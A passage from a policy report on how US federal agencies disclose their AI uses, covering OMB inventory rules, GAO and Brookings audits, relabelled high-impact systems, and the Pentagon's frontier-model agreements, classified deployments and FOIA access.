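There is a good case for consolidated reporting. Readers would learn little if forty agencies each described how they use AI to edit emails, and the 2020 order would have excluded AI in word processors altogether. But the categories carry different risks. The list includes generating code and managing cybersecurity controls as well as unlocking a phone with facial recognition. A model that writes code for a payment system could introduce a fault that stops thousands of payments, even if its output is never the basis for a decision about an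 individual claimant.

As a safeguard, OMB still requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually. This safeguard is weaker if an agency reads the "principal basis" test narrowly, because the agency can then report more of its uses by category.

Consolidated reporting also doesn't show how many people use a tool. In an April 2026 conference speech quoted by FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. The published field list doesn't include the number of users, so a reader couldn't find or check this in the inventory.

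### What agencies can leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories. When GAO reviewed the generative AI uses that twelve agencies had reported, it had to leave the Defense Department out of that part of its work. Civilian agencies also omit AI that is a component of a national security system. A department's inventory could therefore list a model's use in office work but omit the same model's use in classified work.

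In 2024, OMB told agencies to publish aggregate metrics about Defense Department uses and about other uses too sensitive to list, which would have given outsiders some idea of how much the inventories left out. OMB dropped that requirement in 2025. The Defense Department must still publish a summary whenever it waives a required safeguard for a high-impact use, although this rule does not cover national security systems.

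Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the agency is developing an application for its own use, the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to move the AI into operations. Agencies have found this exemption hard to apply. NASA told FedScoop that its reported uses rose from 18 to 425 mostly because it included research it had previously left out.

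An agency can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public version if disclosure would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for example where a FOIA exemption applies. The agency must still publish whatever fields it can, and it may not withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. Outsiders have little means of enforcing these rules. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told FedScoop under the earlier rules that agencies interpret the exemptions themselves and that "the public can't easily test those withholdings like they can under the FOIA". OMB asked agencies in its 2024 form why they were withholding a use, but its 2025 list omits that question.

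Entries can be hard to trace from one year to the next. Agencies may delete the ID column from the public version, and they need to report a retired use only once before dropping it. The 2024 rules were stricter about retired uses, but entries still disappeared. The FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, was in the 2023 inventory but missing from the Justice Department's 2024 list, according to FedScoop.

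### How old the information is

OMB first told agencies to submit their 2025 inventories by November 4 and publish them by December 2. After a 43-day government shutdown, it moved the deadlines to December 22 and January 28, 2026. OMB published the combined inventory on April 14, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so the public could not search all the entries in one place until 76 days after the agencies' publication deadline.

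A new use can go undisclosed for much longer. An agency that started using a chatbot on December 23, 2025, the day after the deadline, could wait until the next inventory to report it. If that inventory followed the same timetable, the entry would become public on January 28, 2027, more than thirteen months after the chatbot went live, and would reach the combined list in April. The vendor could replace the model several times before the entry became public.

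OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year. FedScoop found that several revised their entries around April 2026, when agencies had to make high-impact uses comply with the risk rules or stop them. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. An analyst who downloaded an inventory in February would need to download it again in May to find these changes.

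OMB had not publicly released guidance for the 2026 inventory by early December 2026, though it may have circulated some internally, as it did the year before. The first version of the 2025 guidance, dated June 27, became known because FedScoop obtained a copy. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* noted that OMB had published the guidance online in earlier years. OMB's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, only later directed readers to a folder of reporting instructions. Agencies must still produce an inventory every year, but outsiders don't yet know which questions agencies will answer in the next one or when it will be published.

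## How complete and accurate the inventories are

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* describes this as a 105 percent rise from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings puts the rise at 69 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they use different counts for 2024. The news article *Federal AI use cases double in 2024, new report shows* traces the 1,757 to a list from 37 agencies on OMB's GitHub page. The Brookings percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,133. Agencies probably filed more entries after the first count, so 69 percent is likely the better figure.

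Sources also differ on the number of agencies. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted something, and Brookings counts 41 that described individual uses. Under OMB's consolidated reporting, an agency whose only AI use is drafting emails with a chatbot could count as submitting without adding to the 3,611 individual uses. That may explain the difference of 15 agencies, though neither source confirms it.

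### Growth in entries and growth in use

Even the 69 percent figure probably overstates how much more AI agencies are using. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly by listing research, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop there had been no major change in its use of AI. NASA's 2024 total had also been unusually low. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NASA and the Energy Department both said a clarified definition of research had reduced their totals that year. Energy's total then rose 330 percent in 2025, to 340. Without these two agencies, the government-wide rise is about 40 percent.

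| Basis of comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Brookings | about 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Brookings, without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The total also includes systems at very different stages. Global Government Forum counts 1,818 uses, about half the total, that agencies have deployed or piloted. Most of the rest are plans, and agencies had already retired roughly 9 percent of the total. Agencies also disagree about what to list. Brookings found that some had listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once.

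Some of the growth is surely real. At 11 agencies that GAO compared, uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Frontier models are a type of generative AI. To get these numbers, GAO had to confirm with the agencies which entries involved generative AI, which an ordinary reader of the inventory can't do.

### Missing information about safeguards

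Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings study is the broadest outside check of the 2025 inventories. She compared three years of entries and interviewed 11 current and former federal employees. In 2025, agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", or 12.3 percent of the total. In 2024, they gave the equivalent labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", to 351 uses, or 16.5 percent.

More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. Wirtschafter counted "in process" as a missing answer if the system was already running. That seems fair, since agencies are supposed to test and assess these systems before deploying them. An outsider can't tell from a blank field whether the agency skipped a safeguard or did the work and didn't record it.

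The 85 percent figure may also have gone out of date quickly. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, updated its inventory around the compliance deadline in April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the department filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Ninety complete entries would be 20 percent of all high-impact uses and a larger share of the deployed ones, so the incomplete share could not be above 85 percent. Wirtschafter must have used the earlier version or judged some of the new answers incomplete.

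### Uses that lost their risk label

Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Among the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 were still labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies explained the change by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses gained the high-impact label, including some for medical diagnosis.

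The number of downgrades could be higher. The matches cover only about 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, and the study could not trace the other 144 or so. Agencies may have renamed, retired or deleted them. Permanent ID numbers would have made most of them traceable, but OMB left these numbers out of its combined lists in 2023 and 2024, and several agencies published none in 2025.

Offices also applied the "principal basis" test differently, even within one department. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed the high-impact label whenever it judged that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept the label on such uses while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners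 will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

Two departments account for about half of the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. DHS listed 46 of them in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had another 13.

HHS's labelling is harder to accept. It had nearly 450 entries, more than any other agency, but labelled only two high-impact, neither of which was in full operation. Veterans Affairs, which also does a great deal of medical work, labelled 59 percent of its entries high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that none of the four uses HHS had flagged in 2024 kept a risk label. One was a tool that read reports about the safety of children released from government care and recommended which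 to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions extracting data from the reports and checking that they are complete, but not prioritising them.

The lower label could be reasonable if HHS removed the prioritising function, but if it only rewrote the description, the entry now omits the tool's riskiest function. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its published justifications are about two sentences long.

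### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline for applying OMB's minimum safeguards to high-impact uses. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation and DHS had not posted updates.

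Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some uses. The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from an AI records system, and the Energy Department removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Copilot change could be a correction, since a general office assistant may never have been high-impact. But relabelling a use just after the deadline also removes the obligation to complete the safeguards, and Energy did not respond when FedScoop asked about the change.

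DHS posted its update in late July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields but had also deleted some earlier answers. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published in January. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard fields there too. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. Anyone who read only the July version would not know that the earlier answers had existed.

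An agency that can't meet a required safeguard is supposed to get a written waiver from its chief AI officer, who can grant one if, for example, the safeguard would seriously impede a critical operation. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop described only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It waived the independent review requirement for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had not classed that tool as high-impact.

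Waivers would be better for oversight than changed labels because they require a written reason for each missing safeguard and keep the use on the high-impact list. Given the unfinished fields and changed labels, waivers are more likely rare because agencies avoid the rules in other ways than because they follow them.

### What auditors found inside agencies

Analysts like Wirtschafter can find gaps in published entries, but they are unlikely to notice a use that an agency never listed. Auditors can look for unlisted uses by interviewing staff and comparing the inventory with internal documents.

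GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early audit of the inventories, examined 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses for fiscal 2022. Only five had provided comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The inventories have since become more detailed, so these numbers are a poor guide to their present quality, but more recent audits have found similar problems.

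The most thorough review covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 126 active AI uses in the agency's internal inventory as of June 2025. The IRS considered 65 of them too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so more than half could lawfully be left out of the public version. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. For example, more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

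One entry covers a model that was first used to select tax returns to audit for research. Two other IRS units later started using it to select taxpayers for audits based on their risk of noncompliance, but the inventory still had only one entry. IRS officials argued that this was a single use because the goals were similar. GAO disagreed, and its position seems right, because a mistake in a research sample has different consequences from a mistake in choosing whom to investigate. The inventory can therefore miss a new, riskier use of a model it already lists.

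Some IRS uses of AI appeared in the agency's inventory late or not at all. In November 2022, staff began work on a tool for spotting insider threats, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. The inventory also omitted several contracted tools that help criminal investigators gather information online. AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities was missing too, until GAO pointed it out. The officials responsible for missing entries knew about the agency's AI rules but did not realise they applied to contracted AI.

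The IRS could have looked for such tools in its own contracts. As of May 2025, its procurement office had not reviewed them for AI, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Procurement officials warned that a keyword search could miss some uses, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. Outsiders face the same problem when they search award descriptions. A tool that a contractor supplies under a vague description can therefore be both missing from an inventory and hard to find in the award data.

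Contracting documents from the Small Business Administration (SBA) show a project that the inventory left out. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the agency published no inventories for 2021 through 2024, although FedScoop reports that it had been using AI against pandemic loan fraud since at least 2021. The agency's first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses.

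The SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a further review in September. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the review found the inventory was missing a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January, under the name "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". That name doesn't mention AI, so a keyword search might well have missed it.

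The timing may partly excuse the omission, since agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories in December. The dispute over risk is harder to excuse. SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general thought the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

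### What the public learned about Mobile Fortify

Despite these failures, the inventories have disclosed facts that agencies had not previously confirmed. The clearest example is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents photograph a person's face and compare it with government records. The news site 404 Media had revealed the app's existence, but the public did not know for certain who supplied the technology. DHS named the supplier, the electronics company NEC, in its inventory on January 28, 2026. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes this as the first official confirmation.

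DHS listed the facial recognition app separately for ICE and CBP, gave May 2025 as the start date and labelled both uses high-impact. ICE disclosed that it had not finished its impact assessment or its plan for monitoring harm. It had no process for appealing a result and no adequate fail-safe. CBP, by contrast, reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" for the same app, as Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says* notes.

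These entries showed that ICE had been using the app for about eight months without a finished assessment. OMB's rules called for one before deployment, though the April deadline for full compliance had not yet passed. Critics no longer had to rely on leaks or anonymous sources for this information, because the department had disclosed it.

The entries left out a great deal. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used other federal records to report the size of the image collection behind the app. No single entry explained how the systems connect, so Biometric Update had to read several together to work out that ICE agents were sending faces and fingerprints to systems that CBP manages.

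Mobile Fortify is a specialised facial recognition tool, not a frontier model, but the same inventory also listed a tool that used a general-purpose model. ICE reported that it had begun using OpenAI's GPT-4, by then an old model, to read and score job applicants' résumés. It labelled the tool high-impact and listed its testing as unfinished. By July, ICE had retired the tool. A reader who compared the two versions of the inventory could learn the model, its task, its start date and roughly when ICE stopped using it, which is unusually good coverage. A similar tool might get less scrutiny now because of the Office of Personnel Management's August advice on AI in hiring.

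An entry can also be accurate but misleading. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the entry for a Palantir product called ELITE, describes generative AI that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. DHS decided that it was not high-impact, partly because its output was limited to address data. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes a much broader product that maps potential deportation targets and opens a file on each person. 404 Media also reported that ICE uses it to decide which neighbourhoods to raid.

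The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that the inventory significantly understates ELITE's power. The inventory entry and the guide may not conflict, since DHS could be describing only the AI component, while the guide covers the whole product. But the entry barely indicates what agents do with the addresses. Even so, it was part of the first DHS inventory to name Palantir, and it gave reporters and campaigners an official description to compare with the guide.

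### Remedies that analysts propose

Wirtschafter wants OMB to give every use in its combined inventory a consistent ID and to press agencies for full details of their safeguards. She also proposes turning AI.gov into an archive of current and past documents. IDs and an archive would cost little, and they would make it much easier to trace the roughly 144 missing uses and find the answers that DHS deleted. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that agencies should justify every downgrade in writing. That would explain why an entry changed, which IDs and old copies of the inventory would not.

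GAO's proposals would do more to find uses that agencies never listed. It recommended that the IRS identify all its existing contracts involving AI and tell the officials in charge of them which rules apply. It suggested that procurement staff work with the agency's AI specialists to choose search terms, or use the AI search in the IRS's existing contract management software. For sensitive criminal investigations, the IRS could put a brief description in the main internal inventory and keep the details in a separate one.

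GAO also suggested making staff complete the key fields when they first submit an entry. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it may struggle to carry them out. It reviewed each entry for quality until early 2025, when it suspended the reviews because of staff cuts.

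## Defense agreements for frontier models

GAO was able to check the IRS's AI inventory and find gaps in it. The Defense Department publishes no such inventory, so outsiders have to work out how the military uses frontier models from announcements, award records and whatever contract text becomes public. Its best-known purchases of these models are the deals it made in June and July 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules.

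### How other transaction agreements work

The FAR prescribes terms for standard federal contracts. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", in the words of GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), and negotiate whatever terms the contracting official thinks the government needs. In 1989, Congress gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the power to use these agreements. It later extended that power to the whole Defense Department and broadened it from research to prototypes and production. The department committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

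Toh and Ayoub point out that the agreements are exempt not only from the FAR but also from the laws that promote competition and the requirement to certify cost and pricing data, and that companies can keep more of the rights to technology the government paid them to develop. Procurement ethics rules still apply, and officials must still hold a competition where practicable.

The law behind the four deals is the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It defines a prototype broadly enough to include a pilot or a new military application of a commercial product, so an existing chatbot can qualify. An agreement must also meet one of four conditions:

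- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

The award records for the AI deals mention significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding, so the department apparently relied on nontraditional status. That status has little to do with a company's size. GAO counts Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion in these agreements from fiscal 2021 through 2024.

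The required approvals depend on the agreement's expected cost. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the agreement meets the legal conditions and that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the department must also notify the congressional defense committees 30 days in advance. The four AI agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the department did not have to give Congress advance notice because each is a separate $200 million agreement. The department wanted four suppliers, which is an ordinary reason to sign separate agreements.

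### From prototype to production

If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award that company the production work without another competition. The department itself decides whether the prototype succeeded. The production deal can be a new other transaction agreement or a standard contract. *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, a defense purchasing rule, exempts the standard contract from the usual competition requirements. For production deals above $100 million, officials must notify the defense committees when they use this authority, but need not do so earlier.

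The AI agreements seem well placed to use this route. Award records describe the OpenAI and Anthropic deals as competed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". The department could therefore move from a pilot to a much larger purchase without posting a new solicitation.

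GAO examined 18 weapon systems that began with prototype agreements and found that ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts without using the follow-on authority. Officials said standard contracts gave them more insight into costs. But Space Force officials thought the follow-on authority suited one of their projects because it was smaller and mostly software, as many AI tools are.

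### What outsiders can still find

Outsiders can consult the federal contract database and the department's daily list of large awards. USAspending often omits other transaction agreements. GAO found more than $40 billion in these agreements that agencies had not reported there, and noted that Congress had not included them among the awards agencies must report. In 2026, GAO told a Senate committee that reporting was still inconsistent. *H. R. 2069*, a House bill from March 2025, would make this reporting mandatory.

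A record can also name the wrong company. About half of the department's spending on prototype agreements in fiscal 2021 through 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies that usually have a separate organisation to manage their awards. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 of them, or 16 percent, named the managing organisation as the company doing the work. A developer working through a consortium, like one that sells through a reseller, could therefore be missing from the record because the intermediary is named instead.

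Even a direct deal with a famous company can escape notice. In March 2026, Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million agreement to provide "AI platform training" to the military's cyberwarfare command. Although anyone with a SAM.gov account could view the record, the only earlier discussion Poulson found was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm.

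### Four announcements and four short records

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which signed the deals, said in July 2025 that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO (2025)). Breaking Defense (2025) described these workflows as semi-autonomous AI agents, like virtual assistants, that complete mundane tasks. The only description of the work in the daily contract list was that each company would build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains".

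OpenAI's announcement of the $200 million project gave mostly administrative examples, such as improving how service members get health care, along with cyber defense. An unnamed official in the digital and AI office told DefenseScoop that the work was needed "to increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". Both descriptions can be true, but OpenAI's gives a much milder impression of the project.

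The award records add little, and they understate the agreements' maximum value. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the record for OpenAI's agreement, gives a maximum value of $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced ceiling. The other three records have the same problem, so the four maximum values add up to about $8 million instead of $800 million. Officials seem to have entered the amount obligated at the start as the maximum value. The Brookings totals have the opposite problem, because they used ceilings that made spending look much too large.

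The xAI record is harder to find than the others because a search for "xAI" or "Grok", the name of its model, could miss it. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the company as AIQ Phase LLC and describes the purchase as "Frontier AI AIQ Prototype". The department named four companies, and the records for the other three use their familiar names, so this one must be xAI's.

OpenAI's record also shows that procurement data can reveal little about a major change to an agreement. The company signed amendments on February 6 and February 27, 2026, and the second allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. By March 31, when an official last updated the record, the maximum value had risen by one dollar since the original award and the end date had moved back a year. The description did not mention classified use.

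### What the agreements say

In September 2026, the news site The Intercept published details from more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the agreements involve much more than buying software.

Under all four agreements, the companies and the department would share information with each other. The companies could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and what future models might do. Google would also brief officials on how US adversaries use AI. The July 2025 announcement said that the deals would help the companies understand national security needs, but it did not mention access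 to military plans.

This exchange could make the models safer to use. A developer that knows what a military planner needs can test for the relevant mistakes, and officials who know a model's weaknesses are less likely to rely on it for the wrong job. The exchange also gives the four companies influence over the strategy of a customer they hope to sell more to.

The companies must also take part in risk forecasting and in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real-world situations. The agreements describe risk forecasting as a way for the department to understand the dangers of upcoming models and "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessments.

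In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Khlaaf argued that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the schedules of these four contracts allowed. This is a good reason not to treat the forecasts as proof of safety, and a forecast about future models can't replace testing the model that soldiers are using. The forecasts are still useful because a developer usually learns what its next model can do before anyone else does.

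The documents reveal least about changes made after the first signing. Later versions added deliverables, the products and services that a company must supply, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a heading about testing, evaluating and refining its "Mission Models", but the text below it is blacked out. An earlier version has readable text there, though OpenAI and the department say that version was a draft.

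The February 27 amendment also lets OpenAI place its engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run military operations. Engineers on site could notice misuse or failures that the company would otherwise never hear about. It is not clear from the published text whether they have any duty to report such problems or power to act on them.

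The answer may be in a section of the amendment called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The heading shows that the two sides agreed on something about oversight, but the section could either give OpenAI the right to monitor how the military uses its models or limit that right.

The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI. Their agreements for classified networks may contain one, but the government had not yet released them, so the comparison is between OpenAI's classified amendment and the other companies' earlier prototype deals.

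### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year. Anthropic was not among them because it had refused to accept the Pentagon's terms without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

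Other accounts list eight companies. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, adds Oracle in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and cites a May 1 Guardian headline that also gives the number as eight. Oracle was probably a late addition to that day's announcement.

The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for systems that handle classified information. The department said the technology would be for "lawful operational use". According to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), it was unclear which products the deals included. This matters because the companies sell different things. NVIDIA is best known for chips but also releases language models, and Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product.

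The department planned to offer the products through GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which it had launched about five months earlier with Google's Gemini. It said more than 1.3 million personnel had used the portal, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents.

The portal had many users, but the number of prompts suggests that many of them used it lightly. Even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per person over five months, or roughly 14 a month. A small group may have used it much more than that, and one prompt to an agent can start a long series of actions. The figures also combine everyone on the portal, so they do not show how many people used a particular model or used one for classified work.

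### The seven questions before and after the release

The table compares what the public could learn about these deployments from announcements and award records with what the September documents added.

| Question | Before the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version? | The developers' names; Gemini on GenAI.mil at launch | A reference to OpenAI "Mission Models", with no version |
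| Who uses it, and how widely? | 1.3 million people on GenAI.mil, with no count for each model | OpenAI engineers can work alongside combatant commands |
| For what tasks? | "Warfighting and enterprise domains"; examples from companies | Areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems |
| With what access? | Classified networks | What information the companies can receive, but not what the models can read or do |
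| Under what limits? | "Lawful operational use"; the companies' own accounts | A heading for OpenAI's oversight terms |
| Tested how? | Almost nothing | Duties to forecast risks and hold exercises, but no results |
| What has gone wrong? | Nothing | Nothing |

The released agreements are most informative about the tasks the models are intended for. Under the agreements, the companies will refine their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", which is more specific than anything in the original announcements. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. The release is much more useful for understanding that relationship than for judging whether a particular deployment is safe.

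### What Congress gets instead

The department keeps internal lists of its AI projects. Toh and Ayoub cite a report that its unclassified spending alone covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. A 2024 national security memorandum from President Biden requires defense and intelligence agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses of AI, but doesn't require them to send it to Congress or publish it. Officials who oversee AI must report to their agency heads each year, and the agencies publish those reports only as far as they consider practicable. As of March 2026, the Trump administration was still deciding how to revise the memorandum.

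Congress gets more information about contracts and weapons than about AI models. The main reporting duties come from defense authorization acts, the yearly laws that set military policy:

- The fiscal 2019 act requires an annual report on prototype agreements that covers the participants, payments, purpose and status of each project. The report must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.
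- The fiscal 2025 act told the department to set up a way to track awards to small businesses and nontraditional contractors by December 2025.
- Since 2025, the department has had to tell the defense committees when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and to give the weapon, the reason and the duration.

The report on prototypes comes closest to covering the four AI deals, but its accuracy is doubtful. In the fiscal 2023 edition, the department listed 48 standard production contracts that had followed prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven were standard contracts. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data collection form, and they restored it the following year.

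The waiver notices cover a narrower risk because the policy applies only to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and to some less autonomous weapons. According to Toh and Ayoub, a language model that suggests targets to an officer falls under the 2024 memorandum instead. The department could therefore notify Congress that it had waived a review for a drone without disclosing the model that helped choose where to send it.

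A prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine the company's records, as some standard contracts do. The requirement does not apply to a company that had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, so a start-up new to federal work could be exempt. The Defense Department can also waive the requirement, but it must first notify Congress and GAO and explain why.

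Members of Congress can also request information directly. Two months after the May agreements, Senator Warren, who sits on the committee that oversees the military, was asking for basic facts about them. Her July letter requested the full text of all the agreements and asked whether the companies had accepted the same terms, how the department picks a model for each task, how it tests accuracy, and whether it uses AI to select targets. These questions overlap heavily with the seven in the table.

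### The case for speed and secrecy

The department argues that ordinary purchasing is too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. Hegseth has called the pace of weapons buying "unacceptably slow", and in March 2025 he made other transaction agreements one of the default ways to buy software. The next month, the president ordered the department to prefer them more widely. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy also calls for removing barriers to adoption.

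Some evidence supports this view. Companies have told GAO that long waits, special accounting systems and worries about intellectual property make the Pentagon an unattractive customer. Space Force officials said that a prototype agreement cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months. That is a substantial time saving for a frontier model, which a newer version may replace within months.

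Toh and Ayoub reply that the department is cutting safeguards while it speeds up. Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. They also doubt that other transaction agreements help new entrants much, because large technology companies compete for them on equal terms with start-ups. This criticism partly fits the four AI deals, because Google was not new to defense work, although Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly new to it.

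The case for secrecy is strongest for details that an enemy could exploit, such as a model's known weaknesses or the operations that depend on it. It is weaker for facts such as how many people use each model or which company supplies it. The department has already published a total number of users and a list of suppliers, so it apparently does not think either would help an adversary. The need for speed does not justify withholding such facts either, since the department would already have them.

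The annual report on prototype agreements already has an unclassified part and a classified annex. The department could list each model's name, supplier and number of users in the unclassified part, and describe its tasks, test results and failures in the annex. The public would still learn little about military operations, but the defense committees would no longer have to write letters to get basic facts.

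## Requests and lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act

The Intercept got the text of the Pentagon's AI agreements by suing under FOIA. For someone outside government, a FOIA request is usually the only way to read an AI contract.

FOIA gives people a right to existing agency records. An agency has to search for them, but it doesn't have to explain them or create new ones to answer a question. A requester who wants to know what mistakes a benefits agency's chatbot has made must guess which document would contain the answer and describe it well enough for agency staff to find it.

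### How a request proceeds

The caller who received one of the 37 wrong letters might request the chatbot order and its modifications, the January test results, and any report on the April errors. The award record helps because staff can use its contract identifier to find the right file.

The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release the records, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often miss these deadlines, partly because the FOIA office seldom holds the records. For example, in *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (2024), the journalist Joseph Cox sought records on a single award to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. The Navy sent him to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which received his request on December 6, 2024 and passed it to another office to search. That search was due by February 2, and staff later estimated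 that they would finish on April 23. In September 2025, the request was still listed as awaiting a response.

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency must notify a company and give it time to object before releasing commercial information that the company has marked as confidential. The agency decides whether to release the material, but the company can sue to block it. For the call-centre chatbot, the agency would probably consult the reseller, which might then need to ask what the developer considers secret.

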